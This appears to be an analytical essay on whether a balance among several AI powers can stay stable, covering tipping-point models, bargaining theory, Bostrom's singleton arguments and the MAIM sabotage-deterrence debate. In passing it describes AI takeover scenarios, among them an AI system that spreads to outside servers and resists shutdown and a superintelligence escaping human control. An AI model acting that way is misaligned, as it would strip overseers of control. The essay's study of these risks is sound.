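# Keeping a balance among several AI powers stable, and how small shocks can end it

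## What a balance among AI powers is, and what it means for it to be stable

A multipolar AI balance is a situation in which two or more actors hold advanced AI and none of them can dominate the rest. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars have long argued over whether rival powers of comparable strength keep the peace or endanger it. AI complicates the question because it may help its holders develop better AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in checks on their use, describes the worry that an initial lead could speed up work on AI and other technologies, and so quickly alter the balance between states.

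### Poles, dominance and disorder

A pole is an actor strong enough that the others cannot simply impose their will on it. Its strength does not have to come mainly from AI. A country with a large nuclear arsenal is still a pole even if its models are a year behind the best, because nobody can safely coerce it. A balance with exactly two poles is bipolar.

Such a balance can end in concentration, where one actor comes to dominate all the others. It can also end in disorder, where nobody dominates but the rules and restraints among the poles fail through war, cascading accidents or unchecked competition. Definitions can easily overlook disorder. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include a ruinous war without a victor. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch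 and Singer, 1964) defines stability more strictly, as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. Deutsch and Singer expected war to become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles toward many, but they excluded in a footnote any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons, which AI may bring.

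A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom, who coined this use of the word, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that the agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enough agents enforce on one another would qualify. Concentration and singleton therefore overlap but are not the same, since a treaty body with real powers of enforcement could grow into a singleton without conquest. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run. He also warns that forcing one on powers able to resist could be harmful, and that trying to prevent one could also be harmful in some situations.

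Power usually becomes concentrated when one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later book, participants argued over whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought a rapid attack on Soviet cities could have secured world dominance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to surrender after losing a few cities. Nobody can settle this question, and a government facing a rival's new AI system would have to make a similar guess in advance.

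### Who the poles might be

Most writing on the subject assumes that the powers are states. States have territory and arsenals, they rarely disappear, and diplomats know a good deal about deterring them and signing treaties with them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes today's AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China as the dominant states.

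But Segal also treats the leading AI companies as geopolitical actors. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research money in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand their systems better than their regulators do, and they could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax. A balance among companies would be strange, though, because each company is subject to some government's law, and a government that nationalised its laboratories would turn several poles into one overnight.

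If the poles are AI systems, they are hard to count, because software can copy itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) that escaped human control might become the dominant power in place of any state. An analysis that counts only governments would miss that outcome. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that peace among several such systems probably requires Δ < 0 for every advanced system, where Δ is a system's net incentive to seize power, since a single system with Δ at or above zero could drag all the others into conflict. The paper's formal results cover only one AI and one human, so they don't establish this. The conjecture still shows why it matters whether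 the poles are states or AI systems, because the remedy for an aggressive state is to deter it, while part of the remedy among AI systems is to build them so that the incentive never arises.

These kinds of pole can also be nested. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides society into people, the state, enterprises and AI, and judges stability by whether each can effectively check the others' power. A country that can match its foreign rivals might still fail that test at home.

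### Small shocks, large shocks and a moving tipping point

A shock is any change that disturbs the balance. The balance is stable, for a shock of a given size, if it returns to roughly its earlier state afterwards. The words "of a given size" carry most of the meaning, and a little mathematics shows why. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review of sudden shifts in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, use an equation simple enough to borrow:

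$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,(x-a)(x-b)$$

Let x stand for the leading pole's advantage over its nearest rival, in months. (The AI interpretation and the numbers that follow are purely illustrative.) The constant c is positive, and a is smaller than b. The lead stops changing at a and b, but only a is stable. Suppose a is 2 and b is 8. Between them, the first bracket is positive and the second negative, so the lead shrinks back toward two months as rivals copy, hire and catch up. Above 8, both brackets are positive and the lead grows faster and faster, so b is the tipping point. If the lead starts at two months, a breakthrough that adds five months takes it to 7, and it shrinks back toward 2, but one that adds seven months takes it to 9, and it keeps growing.

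Now suppose b gradually falls to 4, perhaps because AI systems have taken over more of the research that builds their successors. Without a shock, the lead stays at two months and the balance looks the same as before. But it has become more fragile, because a jump of three months, which the earlier balance would have absorbed, now takes the lead to five months, past the edge.

In the meantime, recovery slows. Near a, a small disturbance dies away at the rate c(b − a), which in the example falls from 6c to 2c, so recovery takes three times as long. Scheffer and colleagues describe this slowing as a possible warning sign, together with wider swings and a growing resemblance between the system's state at one moment and the next. These signs seem unlikely to give much warning about AI powers, because the method suits a system that takes many small shocks while conditions change gradually. A handful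 of poles provide few comparable shocks, and one large shock can push the system past the tipping point without any gradual approach. Even for natural systems, most of the work behind these signs had used simple models.

A real balance also has more than one dimension, so a single tipping point can't fully describe it. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) compares two ways to measure how much disturbance a system can take. Basin stability is roughly the share of shocks, from a class chosen beforehand, after which the system returns to its original state. The stability threshold is the size of the weakest shock that can knock it out of that state for good. A balance might survive nineteen shocks in twenty and still be ended by a small one in a direction where it is weak. The threshold seems the better guide among rivals, because an adversary can choose where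 to push.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. One indicator that *The Digital Gorilla* proposes is whether power shifts gradually enough for the other actors to adapt. A six-month lead gained in a week is a different shock from the same lead gained over three years, because it leaves the others less time to respond.

### Why equal strength is something else

A balance among AI powers lasts when it is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can improve its own position by acting alone. The word "balance" misleadingly suggests equal strength, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for an equilibrium.

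Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, worked this out for two states bargaining over territory. Say that state A holds a share q of it and B holds the rest. If they fought, A would win everything with probability p, and fighting would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. In the simplest case, where neither state minds risk as such, war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Neither gains by attacking so long as

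$$p - c_A \;\le\; q \;\le\; p + c_B$$

The balance can be stable even if p is not one half. Suppose A holds 70 per cent of the territory, would win a war with a probability of 70 per cent, and each side's cost of fighting is 0.1. War would give A 0.6 instead of 0.7 and B 0.2 instead of 0.3, so neither attacks. If B then becomes as strong as A while the territory stays divided as before, war is worth 0.4 to B, which holds only 0.3, so equality gives B a reason to fight. If each side knew exactly what the other would accept, they would strike a new bargain. War becomes possible in the model because neither side is sure what the other would accept.

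So the danger comes from the gap between what a pole has and what it could take. The historical studies Powell reviews also don't clearly show that equality makes peace more likely. Some find that even distributions of power are more peaceful, some find the opposite, and one finds that the pattern reversed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

The model has important limits when applied to AI. It covers only two states and holds p fixed, whereas AI could change p quickly. Such a change would create a commitment problem, because a side that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself to honour today's bargain later. The model also assumes that both sides know p. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same two AI programmes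 and each conclude that it would win.

Whether a balance counts as stable also depends on what has to stay the same. In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish system stability, where no state faces a loss of sovereignty, from resource stability, where wealth and power shift only because some economies do better than others. The paper on flexible hardware guarantees similarly distinguishes assurances that AI will leave the balance among major states roughly unchanged from assurances that AI will not threaten any state's sovereignty, for instance by undermining its nuclear deterrent, even if the overall balance shifts. The second, more modest assurance looks easier to give, since no one can promise that every country will get equally rich from AI.

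### The kinds of shock

Seven kinds of shock recur in discussions of an AI balance:

- A capability jump: a laboratory finds a training method that puts its models a year ahead of everyone else's.
- Defection from an agreement: a state that promised to limit its training runs builds a larger data centre in secret.
- Theft or leak: spies copy the weights of the leading model, the numbers that make it work, and carry them to a rival.
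- Accident or loss of control: an AI system spreads to outside servers and its developer cannot shut it down.
- A false alarm: an intelligence agency mistakes a rise in a rival's electricity use for the start of a bid for dominance.
- Seizure of power inside a pole: a head of government uses AI systems that obey one person to dismiss parliament and the courts.
- The arrival of a new pole: a country that used to buy its AI abroad trains a model as good as the best.

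The risk that an AI power is taken over from within probably gets less attention than it should. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state that won an AI race might lose its internal stability. The same could happen to a power that had not won.

Shocks also differ in whether they concentrate AI capabilities or spread them. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed people with knowledge of foreign policy and AI between April and June 2026. They used "concentration" for a world in which two or three actors can build the most advanced models, which would still be several poles in the terms used here. More than 60 per cent of respondents expected a serious accident, or the nationalisation of a leading laboratory, to leave such capabilities in fewer hands, while more than 65 per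 cent expected a major open-source release to spread them. A conflict between the United States and China would concentrate capabilities according to 53 per cent of respondents, and fragment the rules according to more than half. These are the expectations of some 360 people, most of them in North America, so they are more useful as a record of opinion than as a forecast.

### December 2026

In December 2026 the world is far from a settled balance among AI powers. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. These shares are very unequal, but they don't amount to dominance, and each country's nuclear arsenal still protects it from the other much more than its AI does. The two governments' talks about AI have produced no binding limits. Rendall and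 colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress. A 2026 paper from Chatham House argues that the industry may become more multipolar and fragmented, making it harder for one or two actors to dominate. Inside the United States, it is also unsettled whether the firms or the state will govern AI. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the military was using its model. The current competition has two leading countries, several powerful companies and few agreed rules, and no large AI shock has yet tested it.

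### Six views and three questions

Writers hold six main views about the future of a balance among AI powers. Some expect it to end in one dominant power, because whoever leads at the right moment will gain a lead that others can never close. Others think the threat of sabotage can preserve the balance, since rivals would wreck any project that sought dominance. A third group relies on restraint and resilience, arguing that powers that decline to race and can absorb a surprise have less reason to strike first. A fourth group favors inspection and shared institutions so that rivals can verify that others are keeping an agreement. A fifth hopes that many AI powers would check one another, with coalitions forming against any that grew too strong. A sixth expects competition to gradually break the balance down into disorder in which nobody wins.

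Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Does a small lead grow, or fade as rivals catch up? Would the other powers notice a bid for dominance and respond before it succeeded? What do earlier balances and arms agreements show about how long powers that distrust each other can keep to an arrangement?

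## The view that the balance ends in one dominant power

One power could end up dominant even if no country or laboratory wins the present race. Bostrom argues in the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that a balance among several AI powers might form first but not last. It could end if a later technology lifts one power above the rest, if digital minds make much larger organisations workable, or if the powers unite by treaty.

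In the earlier essay where he defined the singleton, Bostrom pointed to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and extrapolated this trend to a single agency for the whole world. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because political units can multiply even while trade and communication tie the world together. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. His 2014 arguments are better because they describe mechanisms that could act on a balance of AI powers.

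### A second breakthrough

Bostrom treats the arrival of machine superintelligence as a first transition, after which several powers might remain. A second transition would be a further breakthrough, big and sudden enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. In his main example, the first superintelligent minds are emulations (human brains copied into software), which later invent a self-improving AI that far surpasses them. A new military technology could also give one power such an advantage.

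A short lead could matter more in the second transition than in the first. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence, say, three days apart, and the first transition is slow enough that this gap gives the leader no decisive advantage. Their machine researchers may now work thousands or millions of times faster than people, so they might develop the next decisive technology in days, hours or even minutes. If that takes ten days, the follower has done seven-tenths of the work by the time the leader finishes. If it takes one day, the leader finishes two days before the follower starts.

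Bostrom acknowledges that the effect disappears if spying and imitation speed up as much as research does, because the follower can then copy the result almost at once. The effect depends on how fast the second transition is relative to everything else that is happening. His argument therefore holds only if invention accelerates more than copying, and he leaves open whether it will.

Bostrom's argument about a second transition fills a gap in the usual case for a singleton. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critique of the singleton hypothesis, traces it partly to the assumption that an AI could repeatedly improve itself until its abilities exploded. But such an explosion would produce "at least one" very powerful agent, in the essay's words, which leaves room for several. Bostrom starts with several and explains how they might become one.

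A single dominant power might also never emerge. In *Superintelligence 17*, from the same online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that a fast-growing population of digital minds could spread its wealth so thinly that nobody would have enough capital for difficult AI research. That seems unlikely to stop a state, which could raise the capital through taxes.

### Copied minds that act as one

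Bostrom suspects that a power would be more willing to use a decisive advantage the second time. It would have superintelligent advice about its options, and it might have less to fear from retaliation because it could restore digital minds from backups. Shulman (2010) had already illustrated the point about retaliation in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. In the example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first would destroy the other completely but lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a disaster for anyone who cares about personal survival. But a superorganism, Shulman's term for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, could accept the losses and run new copies once it had rebuilt the hardware.

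The example considers backups only for the attacker. If backups protect the attacker, they can protect the victim too, and then a first strike no longer destroys the victim completely. The example also doesn't fit a state in which people still make the decisions and would be among the dead.

Shulman's economic argument is stronger. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. The employer could also try different training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that valued their own survival would resist, but members of a superorganism would consent. They would also agree to be deleted before experience changed their values, so a government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one thoroughly tested mind. If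 economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed these practices could quickly outgrow those that banned them.

Bostrom argues that large organisations waste much of the advantage of their size because their members pursue their own interests, and that anyone able to give many digital agents the same goal could avoid much of this waste. Firms and states could then grow well beyond their present limits. The argument does not require the agents to be brain emulations or identical copies. In a blog post labelled as wildly speculative, Beren (2026) applies the idea to AI systems in general, arguing that difficulty communicating and coordinating stops human organisations from gaining overwhelming power, and that AI systems would have less difficulty.

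The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. *Superintelligence 17* describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that several powers are the more likely outcome. He observes that loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. As the parts of a big system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift could be expensive. Relying on copies of one mind would also slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies learn in different jobs. Property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains more cheaply. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that they would reach the size of a civilisation.

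Hanson is probably right about that, but a balance can fail well before any organisation reaches that size. It is enough for one pole to adopt the new methods early while the others hold back, perhaps because they find deleting minds abhorrent. If all the poles adopt the methods at about the same time, each grows and none gains on the rest.

### Union by treaty

Powers that cannot defeat one another might decide to merge. Bostrom notes that merging would let them avoid wars and arms races and give them more time to check new AI designs. A power content with a guaranteed share of the future would also avoid a struggle that might leave it with nothing. But a treaty to merge would be hard to enforce. If one power could gain so much by cheating that it no longer cared how the others reacted, detecting the cheating would not be enough. The powers would need an agency strong enough to hold its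 own members to the treaty, and that agency would in effect be a singleton. Shulman reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from every ruling superorganism and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so that it could not misuse the secrets it saw. On a larger scale, these arrangements could bind many superorganisms into one global singleton.

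The bargaining could go badly wrong, because some AI systems may be able to make irrevocable commitments and prove it. The first to do so could demand 99 per cent of the gains, leaving the other side to choose between 1 per cent and nothing. If two powers make incompatible commitments, they will reach no deal and may go to war. Bostrom accepts that such a conflict could continue forever, in which case a singleton may never form. But if the powers are ever going to agree, he sees no clear reason why haggling should delay them for long.

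A treaty supports Bostrom's hypothesis better than it supports the view that one power will dominate, because if the former rivals governed a union together, the balance would end without any of them dominating the others.

### A balance has to survive every year

Even if dominance is unlikely to arise in any particular year, it may be likely eventually, because a balance can end at any time, whereas dominance may be permanent once a power achieves it. Hoffman makes a stronger claim in *Paths to singleton*: "Multipolar situations can become singletons, but singletons are always stable." This is partly true by definition, because an empire that fell to its enemies would not count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Whether any real dominant power could meet that standard is an open question.

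Some arithmetic shows how much the asymmetry could matter. If h<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the balance collapses in year t, given that it has lasted until then, its chance of surviving T years is

$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

Nobody knows the real values of h, so the table below is only an illustration. All three cases start with a risk of 2 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives indefinitely |
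|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| Falls slowly, as 1/(t + 49) | 49% | 33% | 0% |
| Halves every decade | 68% | 67% | 67% |

If the risk of collapse stays constant, the balance will almost certainly collapse eventually, however small the risk is. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how advanced AI could make institutions last, uses the same reasoning to argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering some stable state will eventually enter one.

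The risk doesn't have to stay constant, though. In the last row of the table, the balance has about a two in three chance of surviving its first few dangerous decades and is nearly safe after that. In the middle row, the risk falls to 1 per cent in year 51 and half a per cent in year 151, but the balance is still certain to end eventually because the risk falls too slowly. The balance has a chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risks, summed over all future years, come to a finite total. Its defenders therefore have to keep reducing the risk fast enough to keep that total finite.

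The calculation also includes every kind of collapse, though some would lead to disorder instead of dominance, and a new balance might follow. The longer a balance survives, the more reason there is to think that its yearly risk of collapse was low from the start.

### How long dominance could last

The asymmetry also depends on dominance being permanent. Suppose that each year a balance has a 2 per cent chance of turning into dominance, and dominance has a chance d of breaking up into a new balance. In the long run, the world spends a share 0.02/(0.02 + d) of its time under a dominant power. This share is 100 per cent if d is zero, about 95 per cent if d is 0.1 per cent, and 50 per cent if d is 2 per cent. Past dominant powers have always fallen eventually, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect AI to be different.

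*AGI and Lock-in* describes how a world government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, to avoid what has brought down past governments. Some fell to foreign armies, as when the Second World War ended Hitler's supposed thousand-year empire after 12 years. Others fell when rulers grew old and died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers or police changed sides. A world government would have no foreign enemies. It could store its founding values in digital minds, protect them against copying errors and keep backups worldwide. For a hard decision, it could start up fresh copies whose values had not had time to drift. Loyal AI systems could replace the human soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel, and there could eventually be enough of them to assign one to watch each person.

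The paper concludes that such institutions could last for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. This claim is about feasibility, and the paper barely discusses how likely anyone is to create them. The case for millions of years on Earth is stronger, because a government could achieve that by stopping all progress. The most doubtful part is whether AI systems that must keep learning about the world can keep the same goals. The paper also notes uncertainty about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a centralised world. It cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. If that is right, permanence would depend much less on immortal rulers than on replacing the people whose support a ruler needs.

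None of this explains how a balance would give way to dominance. The paper starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, or one that most of the world's powers have agreed to create. The same methods could also preserve a pluralist settlement. AI systems could guard democratic voting, basic rights or a ban on certain weapons. Powers that disagreed deeply could jointly design systems to embody a compromise, and arm them to enforce it. So even if the world is bound to settle into some permanent state, it doesn't follow that one power will dominate.

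### One author's odds

Few writers have put numbers on these outcomes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, does so, but its estimates are one author's judgement and are not based on a model or survey. The author expects advanced AI to shift the balance of power so violently that the unstable period cannot last, and finds it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench itself. The author gives the world around a 50 per cent chance of settling down by the end of 2031.

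The author estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for dominance, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt would avoid existential catastrophe, by which the author means that humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. The chance of dominance by one nation is therefore about 17 per cent. An attempt at a multipolar outcome has a one-third chance of happening and a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance of a multipolar outcome is 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent or so is the chance of catastrophe.

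If catastrophe is avoided, these figures make a multipolar world more likely than a dominant nation, by three to two. They therefore give less support to the view that one power will dominate than the author's account of an unstable period might suggest. But these odds depend heavily on how the essay classifies outcomes. A world in which the nuclear states jointly build one superintelligence to serve them all counts as multipolar, though Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. A world in which an AI has taken over from every human government counts as a catastrophe, although that AI might itself be the one dominant power. A commenter objected that the essay assumed AI would give some nation a decisive advantage before it became a threat to everyone. The author replied that an AI takeover during the contest was the most likely result.

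### What has to coincide

A yearly risk like the 2 per cent used above is the chance that three things happen together. One power has to gain a technology that could be decisive, it has to be willing to use it, and the other powers have to fail to respond in time. Suppose such a technology appears with a chance of 10 per cent a year, its holder would use it half the time, and the others would fail to stop the attempt 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent. If better institutions halved both the chance that the holder would use the technology and the chance that the others would fail to stop it, the yearly risk would fall to half a per cent, and the balance's chance of lasting a century would rise from 13 per cent to 61 per cent.

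To dominate other nuclear powers, the holder of the technology would need to be able to disable their arsenals, or make their leaders believe that it could. It would also need to be confident enough in the result to risk its own survival.

A power that could dominate the others may also choose not to. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which the winner gives up its advantage and shares power with everyone. Such restraint is fragile, though, because it has to work every time. Even a peaceful government might seize dominance if it believed that the next power able to do so would be less scrupulous. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if AI speeds up wars and shifts of power along with everything else, leaders may want far more control simply to stay safe and in office for the rest of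 their lives.

Whether the other powers would fail to respond is the hardest part of the argument to judge from theory alone. A slow bid for dominance would give them time to copy the technology, form a coalition or threaten sabotage. Bostrom's argument is strongest if the second transition ends before they realize it has begun.

A balance may also have to pass this test only a limited number of times. The paper on lock-in describes a point of technological maturity, at which people or machines have invented every major technology. After that, new inventions would no longer threaten the balance. Suppose five potentially decisive technologies remain, and each has the 20 per cent chance of ending the balance implied by the illustrative figures for willingness and failed response. The balance would then have about a 33 per cent chance of surviving all five. If AI research produced them all within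 ten years, the risk in that decade would average about 11 per cent a year, and the world would have little time to build institutions that might lower it.

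## The view that the threat of sabotage can hold the balance

A bid for dominance is less tempting if rivals can wreck it before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published in March 2025. They describe a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They think the world is already close to this condition and want governments to maintain it deliberately.

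### Why rivals would not wait

Suppose one state is about to build a superintelligence alone. If it keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even by making nuclear deterrence useless. If it loses control, the system could endanger every country, including its allies. A rival's survival is at risk either way, and the commitment problem gives the rival little reason to trust a promise of good behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before it is finished.

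They worry most about an intelligence recursion, a project in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation builds the next. As in Bostrom's second transition, faster research would make a short lead matter more. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

The threat also works only if AI projects are easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that they are. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from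 its effort to stay ahead.

Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild and secret to severe and open. A state would start by spying on a rival's project. It could then interfere covertly, move to open cyberattacks, strike data centres physically and, in the worst case, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mild steps gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile, and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

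### What governments would do to keep it stable

Hendrycks and colleagues base their plan for maintaining the regime on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because a country that felt safe behind a shield might be more willing to strike first. AI powers would likewise agree not to fortify their largest data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear that a bid for dominance was coming.

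The powers would also explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would keep AI chips away from smugglers, since a rogue regime or an extremist group might ignore threats that would deter a superpower. They would improve their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, as an alternative to missile strikes, and they would build large data centres far from cities in case missile strikes happened anyway.

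Finally, states would have to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that just runs a popular chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Because human inspectors might learn or leak secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day examine a site and report only whether it complied.

This advice is unusual because a government following it would have to help its rivals keep the ability to damage its most valuable industry, in return for keeping the same ability against them.

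### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after being hit first. The logic is different, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case in a short calculation. Say that a successful first strike is worth V to the attacker and that it has a probability π of destroying the victim's arsenal before the victim can respond. A failed strike brings retaliation that costs D, and the strike itself costs I. Attacking only breaks even if V reaches

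$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of working, and 910 when it has only one chance in ten. A secure arsenal therefore makes attack unattractive even when the prize is large.

The paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence has no equivalent of D. A leader who succeeds dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and a leader who loses control of the system ruins the loser too. MAIM is meant to supply the missing deterrent earlier, while the leader's project is still vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on preemption, and in September 2025 they compared it to the continuing American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

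This difference makes timing more important for sabotage, because a country can still retaliate a day late but may lose for good if it sabotages a day late. MAIM also requires governments to act on a forecast of harm that has not happened yet. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

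Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, visible attacks, a known attacker and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find most of these missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics should not judge a preventive regime by the standards of a retaliatory one. This is a fair point, since MAIM doesn't need an arsenal that survives a first strike, but it does need early and accurate knowledge of what rivals are doing.

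### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would have that knowledge, because spies can count chips and data centres far more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Intelligence agencies might also miss a breakthrough because it came too quickly, or because they had to watch a dozen or more laboratories spread over many sites. And spying to assess a project looks much like spying to copy it, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

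Mistakes could lead to a needless attack or let a real threat go unnoticed. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a bid for dominance and attack. Or it might not notice a new type of model until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that conflict is more likely when governments can't see their rivals' work, but they say this would be true in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because poor visibility is worst for a government whose security depends on attacking at the right moment.

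Their argument that MAIM would bring more transparency is stronger, though David Abecassis had already called it circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet see. Espionage offers a partial way out, because a state can spy on laboratories with weak security, and what it learns could support its first demands for inspections. Spying will become harder as security improves, so the powers would have to agree on inspections fairly soon.

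### A recursion too fast to interrupt

Hendrycks and colleagues give the intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that a recursion might happen too quickly, perhaps in days or weeks, for a rival to identify it and respond. A government that waited until AI systems capable of a recursion were already operating would have almost no margin for error.

Progress toward the line is also gradual. Each new model helps researchers a little more, and there is no obvious point at which this help becomes full automation. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Models can also improve after training, when developers give them new tools, so even the developers don't know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do.

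Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that if this proves wrong, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins. The first point is a forecast, and how much time rivals would have is a question for later. The second concedes most of the objection. Abecassis had already recommended early red lines, drawn at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place, long before any AI system could replace a researcher. Such lines are much easier to monitor, but they would also delay a lot of harmless AI.

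Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But taking down a power grid is a rare and dramatic act, whereas companies automate a little more of their research every month in the normal course of business. A vague line is less likely to stop people who cross it through such small, routine steps.

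### Sabotage without a known author

Under MAD, the victim of an attack knows whom to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods so well that nobody could tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who did it. This answers the objection, since sabotage ruins a project whoever carries it out. A reader's comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article also rightly notes that MAIM concerns attacks *on* AI projects, while part of their worry was about attacks *by* AI systems.

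But the reply fits badly with another part of the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that when talks have failed to make a red line clear, a rival can learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. Anonymous sabotage cannot give that warning, because the rival may put the failure down to a software bug and learn nothing, or may blame the wrong country. Blaming the wrong country is a serious mistake when there are three or more poles, because a state could be drawn into a fight over something a third power did. So a government has to choose, at each rung, between hiding its role and making its warning understood.

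### Doubts about a decisive lead

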